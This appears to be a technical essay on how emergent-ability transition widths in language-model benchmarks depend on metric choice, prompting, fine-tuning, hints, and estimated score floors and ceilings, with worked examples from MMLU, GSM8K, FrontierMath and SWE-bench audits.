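The five-token curve is the one-token curve shifted to the right, so a longer answer lengthens the flat stretch before the rise but doesn't change the width of the rise. The middle column also gives the average share of correct tokens in a five-token answer, a form of partial credit. In this idealised model, switching from exact match to partial credit therefore moves the curve without widening it.

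Exact match looked so much sharper for GPT-3 because the four models spanned only 2.7 orders of magnitude in parameters, less than one full transition in this example. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, partial credit climbs from 50% to 92% in ever smaller steps, while exact match climbs from 3% to 65% and is at its steepest. A graph limited to that range shows partial credit levelling off and exact match rising steeply, though the full curves have the same shape.

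Unlike a logistic curve, this curve is asymmetric. With γ at 0.3, exact match takes 1.7 OOM to rise from 10% to 50% and another 2.7 to reach 90%. Going from 1% to 10% takes only 1 OOM, compared with 2.4 on a logistic curve with the same width from 10% to 90%. A forecaster watching for the first few correct answers therefore gets less warning than that width would suggest.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) nevertheless describes longer chains as having sharper apparent thresholds. The transition does narrow somewhat if p is instead a logistic function of log compute. Raising p to the fifth power then makes the transition 25% narrower, but even an extremely long answer narrows it by only 30%.

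### What the result assumes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula with parameter count in place of compute. It assumes that a good enough model can produce the answer with near certainty, so that the loss on every answer token falls towards zero. It also assumes that one way of writing the answer accounts for almost all the correct outputs, and that the loss falls at the same rate on every token.

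Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo admit that their assumption of independence between tokens is false, but the formula doesn't need it if the loss on each token is calculated given the correct earlier tokens. Multiplying the tokens' conditional probabilities then gives exactly the chance that a model produces the whole answer when it samples at random from its own probabilities. By contrast, a model that always writes its most probable token goes from wrong to right on a given question in a single step. The formula also assumes that all questions are equally hard. Mixing easy and hard ones widens the curve, as averaging model families does.

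If some tokens or reasoning steps improve faster than others, the faster ones are soon nearly always right, and the slowest one then limits the probability that the whole answer is correct. Hu and colleagues prove that improvement, measured by how fast ln(−ln P) falls with log model size, then slows as models grow. The width lies between the 1.34/γ of the fastest step and that of the slowest, so the probability of a correct answer can't rise more steeply than that of its fastest step. On five of eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns, however, they found that improvement sped up, and they conclude that multi-step answers cannot be the reason.

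The width also depends heavily on γ, and the 0.3 above is only illustrative. The exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text would give a width of 27 OOM, but it describes the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues separate this part out and find exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for training tokens. When the compute budget is divided well between the two, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* gives the exponent for compute as the product of these exponents divided by their sum. The result is 0.15, which gives a width of 8.7 OOM.

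Measurements on actual answers give a wide range. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, gave Pythia models 128 word problems from GSM8K and let them make many attempts at each. They fitted

−ln(pass rate) = E₀ + A/C^α

where the pass rate is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The exponent α rose from 0.12 for a single attempt to 0.375 for 10,000 attempts, which would mean widths of 11 and 3.6 OOM. A γ of 0.3 is within this range, but towards the top. For a single attempt, though, the constant E₀ came out at about 2, which caps the pass rate at e⁻², or 14%, and the width formula applies only after dividing the scores by that cap. A second fit, with parameters and training tokens as separate variables, put E₀ as high as 3.9, a cap of 2%. The Pythia models are too weak at this task to show where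 its ceiling is, and an error in the ceiling also distorts the exponent.

Curves of this form can also describe tests that don't require a string of correct tokens. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits −ln Q = A/C^α to 12 benchmarks, where Q is accuracy, corrected for chance on multiple-choice tests. The average R² is 0.986, and the width is again 1.34/α. The paper gives no mechanism for the formula, and the token argument doesn't explain why it fits multiple-choice tests.

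### From likelihood to multiple-choice accuracy

On many multiple-choice tests, the evaluator determines the model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options, without having it write anything. *Item Response Scaling Laws* describes a version in which the evaluator calculates the probability of each option's text given the question, adjusts it for the text's length, and counts the option that is most probable after this adjustment as the model's answer.

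*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines each step of this calculation. The first step is to take the log-likelihood of the correct option, which is the logarithm of its probability among all the texts the model could produce. Taking the exponential gives the probability. Dividing that by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct option's share, and accuracy is 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise.

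One study applied each score to five open model families and twelve benchmarks, and measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute within a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 when the score was log-likelihood. Converting log-likelihood to probability left this share unchanged, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced the share to 40%. The share was about the same with the Brier score and lower with accuracy. The scores ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks, families and statistics.

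Accuracy is harder to predict from compute than the probability of the correct option, because it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. If a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when the other 0.6 is spread evenly, and incorrectly when one wrong option has all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together with compute, but for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. These variations do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them is about as probable as the correct option.

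A made-up question with two options shows how much this can matter. At 10²¹ FLOP, a model gives the right option a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the wrong one 3.2 in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the first probability by 3.2 and the second by 2, so the right option overtakes the wrong one after 2.5 OOM. If the wrong option's probability grew 2.5-fold instead, overtaking would take about 5 OOM, even though the right option's probability grew at the same rate as before.

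Accuracy on this question jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes more probable than the wrong one, so the transition has no width. In the original version, the right option's share of the two options' combined probability takes about 9.3 OOM of compute to rise from 10% to 90%. A whole benchmark's accuracy curve has width because different questions switch at different levels of compute.

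A benchmark's overall score can follow a smooth curve even when results on single questions are hard to predict. When the models share a training recipe, benchmark accuracy can closely follow the probability-based scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits logistic curves that predict accuracy from log-probability, loss and Brier score, and most of them have an R² above 0.95.

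### Which score to use

Anyone measuring how much training compute a task requires should use the score that defines success at that task. For addition that is exact match, and for programming it is whether the code passes its tests. Partial credit suits tasks where a partly correct answer is useful.

If that score is stuck at zero, more sampling can reveal progress without changing the definition of success. Hu and colleagues have the model answer a question until it has been right once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They estimate its success rate, even when it is as low as 1 in 100,000, by dividing correct answers by attempts. They used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a model with 2.4 billion would succeed on 5.987% of attempts at HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The true figure was 5.990%. Their other three predictions of this kind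 missed by between 2% and 19% of the true value. The method does not work for multiple choice, where guessing hides small improvements.

The log-likelihood of the correct answer is better for showing whether small models are learning anything relevant. It has no lowest value, so it has no 10%-to-90% width of its own. It also doesn't necessarily give better forecasts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues predicted their largest model's pass rate from the likelihood of worked solutions, and the fitted constants stabilized with models about five orders of magnitude below the target in compute. When they fitted pass rate to compute itself, the constants stabilized only about two orders of magnitude below the target, but the two methods' predictions were about equally accurate.

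Smoother scores can also be less informative about accuracy. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) compares the Brier score with and without dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options. Without the division, the sharp rise disappeared on arithmetic and on questions in Persian, but not on MMLU. The score also followed accuracy less closely.

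Steady progress on a substitute score therefore doesn't show that usable performance rises steadily. In the earlier table, a model at 10²¹ FLOP gets half its tokens right but only 3% of its answers. For a user who needs correct answers, performance goes from almost useless to 65% over the next three orders of magnitude. Hu and colleagues likewise object to the mirage argument because a smooth alternative does not explain the sudden rise in the score people care about. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that any score, even a smooth one, needs to be compared with a baseline for the task. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and knew of no study that had measured whether people's judgements have a threshold.

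A continuous score can stay closer to exact match if it measures the part of the answer that the model predicts worst. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses the largest loss on any single token and finds that models trained on addition still fall into two separate groups, so all-or-nothing scoring was not the only cause of the split.

A forecaster who uses a smooth score has to convert the result back into the score that matters, and the conversion can magnify small errors. For a 20-token answer, raising the per-token success rate from 90% to 92% raises the share of completely correct answers from 12% to 19%.

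## Fixing the prompt: examples, chain of thought and fine-tuning

A model's score also depends on how the evaluator asks the questions. The evaluator can put solved examples before each question, ask the model to reason in steps, or first train it briefly on similar questions. Each method gives its own curve of score against training compute, so a transition width is specific to both the benchmark and the method.

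### How a prompt can change the curve

A free-answer test could have a floor of zero, a ceiling of 80%, a midpoint at 10²³ FLOP and β = 1.10, which would make the transition 4 OOM wide. A different prompt might move the midpoint to 10²² FLOP, double the steepness, or raise the ceiling to 100%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Original prompt | Earlier midpoint | Doubled steepness | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
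| 10²⁰ | 3% | 8% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10²¹ | 8% | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| 10²² | 20% | 40% | 8% | 25% |
| 10²³ | 40% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 10²⁴ | 60% | 72% | 72% | 75% |
| 10²⁵ | 72% | 77% | 79% | 90% |
| 10²⁶ | 77% | 79% | 80% | 96% |

An earlier midpoint shifts the whole curve left but keeps its width at 4 OOM. The gain is largest in the middle of the curve and shrinks toward both ends. Doubling the steepness halves the width and makes the curves cross, so the new prompt lowers scores for models below 10²³ FLOP and raises them for models above it. A higher ceiling raises every score by a quarter, which adds few points for weak models and many for strong ones, without changing the width.

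Scores from weak models alone aren't enough to separate these effects reliably. Far below the midpoint, the normalised score is close to e^(β(z − z₀)), so raising the ceiling by 25% changes scores by about as much as moving the midpoint ln(1.25)/1.10 ≈ 0.2 OOM earlier.

### Chain of thought

In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples include their working, and the model writes out its own working before it answers. Wei and colleagues called a technique emergent if it gave no benefit, or did harm, until models reached a certain scale. In the results they collected, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only for the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA model, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. On StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, it did so only for a PaLM model that took 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

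Such a threshold is the point where two curves cross, and neither curve has to jump there. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves to base models' scores on GSM8K for three ways of answering. In the first, the model saw solved examples without working and answered directly. In the second, it saw eight examples with working. In the third, it sampled five chains of thought and gave the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. With x as the base-10 logarithm of Llama-2-equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP, the fitted log-odds of a correct answer are

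direct answer: 1.09x − 4.77

chain of thought: 2.04x − 5.53

majority vote: 2.19x − 5.74

The coefficient of x is β, so the widths and midpoints follow directly.

| Way of answering | Width (OOM) | Midpoint (FLOP) | Score at 10²² | Score at 10²³ | Score at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4.0 | 10²⁵·⁴ | 2% | 7% | 18% |
| Chain of thought | 2.2 | 10²³·⁷ | 3% | 19% | 64% |
| Majority vote | 2.0 | 10²³·⁶ | 3% | 20% | 70% |

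Chain of thought nearly halves the width and lowers the midpoint by 1.7 OOM. Adding a majority vote changes little. The curves for direct answers and chain of thought cross at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, where both scores are 2%, and the gap doesn't reach five points until about 4 × 10²² FLOP. An evaluator who tested models only up to 10²² FLOP would have concluded that chain of thought didn't help.

The width for direct answers is the least certain of the three. The fitted curve gives only 17% for Llama 2 70B and its midpoint lies well beyond that model, so the fit relies on data from the bottom of the transition. All three fits also set the ceiling at 100%. If no amount of compute would let models solve every problem without written working, the true ceiling for direct answers is below 100%, and the fit overestimates the width.

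Ruan and colleagues found a smaller effect on BIG-Bench Hard, where they averaged chance-corrected scores over the tasks. Their fitted slopes imply that chain of thought reduces the width from 3.5 to 2.7 OOM and lowers the midpoint by 0.8 OOM.

### Small reasoning models since 2022

By 2025, developers were training even very small models to reason before answering. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested many of them on the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing scores about 0.1%. Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 12.9%, almost the same as the 13.3% scored by the 32-billion-parameter model from the previous generation, Qwen2.5. The half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.2%. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 37% and 65%.

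Written reasoning therefore works in models with less than a hundredth of the parameters that LaMDA needed in 2022. The fall in training compute is probably much smaller, because developers now train small models on far more text. LaMDA's 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP of training covered about 320 billion tokens. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lists Qwen2 0.5B, a small model from 2024, at 12 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about a quarter of LaMDA's total. The AIME scores also come without direct-answer scores for comparison, so they can't show where the two curves now cross.

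### The format of the question

The multiple-choice format tests a skill of its own, because an MMLU prompt lists the options and requires the model to answer with a letter. A cloze prompt leaves out the list, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to each option's text.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried both formats on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With cloze prompts, scores on ARC Challenge and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose without a flat stretch at chance. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, models stayed near chance until between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP and then improved sharply. The sharp rise remained when they used the Brier score. Scores on MMLU itself rose more smoothly with cloze prompts. At least part of the flat stretch on MMLU therefore comes from weak models' trouble with lettered options,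 and small models are particularly prone to choosing "A".

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks one model's performance on several question formats during training. The model became competent at completing factual statements after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000, at multiple choice after 99,000 and at negated multiple choice after 868,000. If every step used the same compute, ordinary multiple choice required 0.15 OOM more compute than completion, and negated multiple choice required 1.1 OOM more than completion.

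The number of solved examples in the prompt varies too. The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard used five for MMLU and GSM8K, 10 for HellaSwag and 25 for ARC. Adding examples sometimes appears to raise a model above chance when it has not. Wei and colleagues note that on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 scored at chance with one example and about 55% with several, but the improvement disappeared on the official test set.

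### Fine-tuning before the test

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a narrower set of data. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* compares fine-tuned models with prompted ones at many points along the curve, using intermediate versions of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. It describes each curve as flat up to a corner and straight after it:

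accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is pretraining loss, B is the floor, E is the loss at which scores start to rise above the floor, and A is the slope after that point. On both MMLU and GSM8K, fine-tuning let weaker models score above the floor, and more fine-tuning data let even weaker models do so. The floor also rose slightly, probably because models learned which answers were common. Always giving the most common training answer scores 2.6% on GSM8K.

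The paper models the moving onset as

E(D) = k (log D)^α + c

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and c are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then predicts where prompted models will leave the floor. Fits to the 3-billion-parameter models alone predicted the onset on four benchmarks to within 0.1 units of loss. The predictions worked with models that had 4.3 times less compute than the first prompted model above the floor on MMLU, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA and the grammar test CoLA, the factors were only 1.9 and 2.3. These factors measure how early the forecast works. But a forecast needs fine-tuned models that have already left the floor, so on MMLU and GSM8K fine-tuning probably brought the onset forward by at least 0.6 OOM.

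Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning shifts the onset on MMLU. Among models trained before November 2023, the onset was at about 10²² FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, it was at about 6 × 10²⁰, or 1.2 OOM earlier. The R² of a straight-line fit of accuracy against log compute also rose from 0.63 to 0.95. If fine-tuning reduces the compute needed to rise above chance by a larger factor than the compute needed to reach saturation, it widens the transition, whereas chain of thought narrowed it on GSM8K.

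Newer models often get some of this practice during pretraining, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call "training on the test task". It includes adding instructions or question-and-answer templates to the pretraining text, and it doesn't require leaked test questions. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 higher on GSM8K than older ones. After fine-tuning every model on the same data, about 100,000 examples for multiple choice and 600,000 for mathematics, they found no significant difference between older and newer models.

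That result matters for any fit that pools model families. All the Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining text included instruction data, scored well above Llama 2 at similar compute. After identical fine-tuning, the three families followed similar trends. Fine-tuning was a less complete correction on harder tests, reducing the gap between old and new models by 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on MATH Level 5, perhaps because the fine-tuning questions resembled those tests less. Fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours of H100 processor time, compared with 400 for the evaluations.

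The choice of fine-tuning data can distort the comparison. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, first on one solved example to teach the model the format, then on the benchmark's questions, where it rewards answers that match the model's own majority answer. Changing the solved example moved the score by less than one point.

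Wang and Heckel applied this method to 7-billion-parameter mathematics models. Versions that developers had tuned for reasoning originally beat the base model by 27 points on average, but the gap nearly vanished once the method was applied. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, kept an advantage, so familiarity with the task doesn't explain all the gaps between tuned and base models. Familiarity may still explain part of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found between base and post-trained models on MATH Level 5.

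### Hints as a substitute for compute

Van Adrichem and colleagues treat help as a second variable alongside compute. They make each question gradually easier and measure accuracy at each level of help, which they call the hint level H. At H = 0 the benchmark is unchanged.

They give hints in three ways. Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and H is the fraction shown. Masking shows the solution with randomly chosen words hidden, and H is the fraction left visible. Both leave out the final answer. Logit mixing adds H times a stronger model's raw token scores to those of the model under test, which then samples each token from the total.

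The cleanest data come from Delphi, a set of language models trained with one recipe at 12 compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested Delphi on 256 GSM8K problems. They also tested four families of post-trained models on AIME and on 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. For each family and type of hint, they fitted a single surface:

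accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁z + β₂H + β₃))

Here z is log₁₀ of training compute, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid, and F is a minimum score that keeps the curve flat until the onset. Accuracy above F stays the same when β₁z + β₂H stays the same. Raising the hint level by ΔH therefore has the same effect as raising log compute by

Δz = (β₂/β₁) × ΔH

One unit of hint is worth β₂/β₁ orders of magnitude (OOM) of compute. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 5, a unit would be worth 2.5 OOM, and showing 40% of a solution would be worth 1 OOM. The width of the sigmoid would be 4.39/β₁, or 2.2 OOM, at every hint level, because a hint moves only the midpoint in this model.

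The Delphi scores give a rough estimate of the real ratio, β₂/β₁. Without hints, models below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Half a solution therefore helped about as much as 3 OOM of compute at the bottom of the curve, which would make the ratio about 6. The formula requires the lines of equal accuracy to be straight, but for masking they bend near the floor, so the ratio may differ higher up. For the post-trained families, z is the logarithm of parameter count, so the ratio is in orders of magnitude of model size.

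The six-parameter surface fits well, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for masking and truncation and 1.7 for logit mixing. By fitting it to logit-mixing results from models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the 10²³-FLOP Delphi model's unhinted score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOP reduced that error by only one point. Across all the model families and benchmarks in their main comparison, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

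Hints help because they separate models that all score near zero. A fake hint that supplies the right answer with probability H tests this explanation. Accuracy then equals H + (1 − H) times the unhinted accuracy, so two models that score zero without help get identical scores at every hint level. Such hints provably cannot improve the best possible forecast, and in tests the forecasts were very poor. Counting a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds also works as a kind of hint, but its forecasts were worse than those from masking and truncation combined.

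The method needs correct worked solutions, and weak models can't always use them. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% under truncation, even when given the whole solution. Logit mixing avoids this problem but can rank models in the wrong order. On AIME, small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than large ones at intermediate hint levels, because their own predictions were less confident and the stronger model determined the next token more often. Random variation between training runs also affects forecasts. With one run per budget instead of several, the average forecast error for Delphi under logit mixing rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Delphi is also the only one of the five families built as a scaling series, so there is still little evidence for a constant exchange rate between hints and compute.

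### Reporting the prompt

Anyone publishing a width should use either one fixed prompt for every model or the best prompt for each model, and should say which. A fixed prompt shows how much extra compute improves scores under given conditions, while the best prompt for each model shows what models at each level of compute can do. The two methods can give different widths even with the same pair of prompts. In the first table of this section, the original prompt has a width of 4 OOM and the one with the steeper curve has a width of 2. Taking the better score at each level of compute gives a width of 3, because the original prompt reaches 10% of the ceiling first and the other reaches 90% first.

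Mixing prompts without a rule can give a worse estimate of the width than using either prompt throughout. If an evaluator used the direct-answer score for a model at 10²³ FLOP and the chain-of-thought score for a model at 10²⁴, the GSM8K curves of Ruan and colleagues would give 7% and 64%. A logistic curve through those two points is 1.4 OOM wide, narrower than the curve for any of the three ways of answering.

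Whichever rule the evaluator follows, the report should give the question format, the number of solved examples, the limit on written reasoning, the number of votes and any fine-tuning data. An evaluator who picks the best prompt for each model should do so using questions that are not in the scored set, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. The evaluator should try the same number of prompts on every model.

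## Setting the floor and the ceiling

Once an evaluator has fixed the prompt, each model has a raw accuracy. Normalising that accuracy requires a floor and a ceiling, and an error in either changes the fitted width.

Suppose a four-option test has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 94% because 6% of its answer keys are wrong, and a true width of 4 OOM. Its β is 1.10, so raw accuracy rises by at most 0.69 × 1.10/4 = 0.19, or 19 points, per OOM. An analyst who assumes that the curve runs from 0 to 100%, and gives it the same greatest slope, gets a width of 1.10/0.19, or 5.8 OOM. In general, when the slopes match at the steepest point,

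reported width = true width × (assumed ceiling − assumed floor) / (true ceiling − true floor)

| Assumed floor | Assumed ceiling | Reported width (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 4.0 |
| 25% | 100% | 4.3 |
| 0% | 94% | 5.4 |
| 0% | 100% | 5.8 |
| 25% | 90% | 3.8 |

The floor matters more here because it is off by 25 points and the ceiling by only 6. The bias also depends on which models are in the fit. Two models at opposite ends of the transition would have raw accuracies of 31.9% and 87.1%, and a straight line through their raw log-odds gives a width of 6.6 OOM.

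A wrong ceiling causes the largest errors near the top of the curve, where changing it from 94% to 100% shifts the compute estimated for a raw accuracy of 93% by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

### Where the floor comes from

Random guessing on a question with k options succeeds one time in k. If the number of options varies, the floor is the average of 1/k over the questions. A test with equal numbers of two-option and five-option questions has a floor of 35%, not the 29% you would get by dividing 1 by the average of 3.5 options.

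A model without the ability being tested can still beat random guessing by always giving the most common answer. If 60% of the answers on a yes-or-no test are "no", this strategy scores 60%. Free-answer tests can have a small floor for the same reason, such as 2.6% on GSM8K. *BetterBench* (2024), which grades the quality of AI benchmarks, gives full marks for reporting a floor only to benchmarks that state the random-guessing score for every task.

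### Scores below chance

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so chance is 25%. Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP struggled to beat chance, and some did worse. Yi-1.5-34B scored 6%, Yi-34B 16% and DeepSeek LLM 67B 21%. Llama 3 8B scored 30% with almost exactly the same training compute as Yi-1.5-34B, about 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

A model that guesses at random could score 21% through bad luck, but not 6%, because scores from guessing on 198 questions have a standard deviation of only 3 points. Epoch AI's explanation is that the models failed to understand the format. The prompt's instructions were to reason step by step and finish with a line containing the word "ANSWER" and a letter. If a model guesses and a share r of its responses end in a readable letter, its expected score is r/4, so a score of 6% would mean that about a quarter of the responses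 were readable.

Scores can therefore climb from 6% to 25% as larger models learn the format, with no gain in scientific knowledge. Fitting the floor as a free parameter will include that climb in the transition. One remedy is to give each unreadable response a quarter of a point, the expected score for a guess. Scoring only the readable responses is riskier, since a model may fail to finish hard questions more often than easy ones. Researchers who consider following the format part of the ability can leave the zeros in and set the floor at 0, but the curve then reflects both format-following and scientific knowledge.

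Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that a model that handles the format perfectly can also score below chance by choosing tempting wrong options. In that case the curve may really fall before it rises.

Scores below the floor have no log-odds, but dropping those models makes the transition look wider. About half of all models that guess will score below 25% by chance, and on a 198-question test the other half will average about 27.5%, so keeping only the higher-scoring half raises the bottom of the curve. Fitting raw accuracy instead of log-odds avoids this problem.

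### Where the ceiling comes from

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed audit of MMLU. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, looking up the original source where they could find it. Weighting the subjects by size, the paper estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way.

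The ceiling is higher than 93.5%, though, because a strong model will still match some of the faulty answer keys. The third column below is a guess at how often that happens.

| Fault | Share of questions | Assumed score of a strong model | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 25% | 1.85 |
| Several correct answers | 1.54% | 50% | 0.77 |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | 0% | 1.42 |
| No correct answer | 0.62% | 25% | 0.47 |
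| Unclear options | 0.44% | 25% | 0.33 |

The losses add up to 4.8 points, which puts the ceiling at about 95%.

Error rates vary widely between subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and a third of the sample had the wrong answer marked as correct. The error rate was 26% in logical fallacies and 25% in college chemistry. Nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had no faults in the sample. Many errors arose when software copied questions from their sources. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and the real option D disappeared. Other questions lack context, such as one in econometrics that refers to an "equation 16" it doesn't include.

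Errors in professional law affect the overall score the most. The questions assume US law, though some don't specify it, and 18% of those sampled were faulty. Because the subject makes up 11% of all MMLU questions, it accounts for about 30% of the estimated errors, three times as much as virology.

### From an error rate to a ceiling

If e is the share of faulty questions, and q is how often a strong model matches the key on them, then

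ceiling = 1 − e(1 − q)

The virology results give a rough value for q. Gema and colleagues report that the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 57% on all the virology questions and 93% on the sound ones. The sound questions were 43% of the total, so they contributed about 40 points to the overall score. The other 17 points came from the faulty questions, which made up the remaining 57% of the total. That makes q about 0.3 and the ceiling about 60%, well above the 43% implied by the error rate alone. The same q gives a ceiling of 95.5% for all of MMLU, close to the estimate from the table.

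Some faults in benchmark questions hardly affect a strong model's score. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples of 15 older benchmarks to make "platinum" versions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions and corrected the answer key for one more, a total of 9% of the sample, although their introduction puts the GSM8K error rate at 5%. Leading models were already scoring about 95% on the original benchmark, so the ceiling can't be as low as 91%. The models were presumably working out what some of the badly written questions meant.

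Among the other benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues removed only 2 of 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, but between 16% and 34% of the questions in three reading-comprehension tests. All these counts are lower bounds, because the method misses a faulty question if every model agrees with its answer key. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model reached 100%. Some of the errors that people had blamed on bad questions were real mistakes by the models, so scores can stop rising below the true ceiling.

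### FrontierMath and coding tests

On a free-answer test, a model has little chance of matching a wrong key by luck, so q is close to zero and the ceiling is roughly 100% minus the error rate. FrontierMath, which contains several hundred very hard problems written by mathematicians, is an extreme example. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then found more. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

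For scores on the old version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, which put the ceilings at 57% and 60%. A raw score of 50% on Tiers 1–3 is therefore 88% of the attainable score. An analyst who assumed a ceiling of 100% would place that model at the midpoint of the transition, when it is almost half a transition width beyond it. If the true width were 4 OOM, a curve with a 100% ceiling and the same maximum slope would have a width of 7.0 OOM.

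Scores alone could not have revealed this, because a problem with a wrong answer key looks the same in such data as one that is too hard. Before the review, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted the problems that any model had solved on any run, which came to 57%. It estimated that even repeated runs of all those models would level off below 70%. The 57% equals the later ceiling, but this may be a coincidence.

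Errors in automatic graders can also lower the ceiling. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, fixing the grader for one problem changed earlier scores, and five models turned out to have solved it. The set has about 50 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

Coding benchmarks usually grade answers with software tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, which suggests a ceiling near 70%. For the older SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Those 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full set of 500, but the real share is probably higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362. In many of the flawed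 problems, the tests rejected working solutions that did not match one particular implementation.

### Reading an audit

Auditors often look where they expect to find errors, so the error rate in their sample can be far higher than in the whole benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) selected cybersecurity questions on which models tended to disagree with the answer key, then checked 998 of them against authoritative sources. The key was wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. In the medical audit in *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 questions, mostly ones that leading models disagreed on or that every model missed, and 125 of its objections stood. That is 20% of the questions reviewed, but removing those 125 questions raised each model's accuracy by only two to three points.

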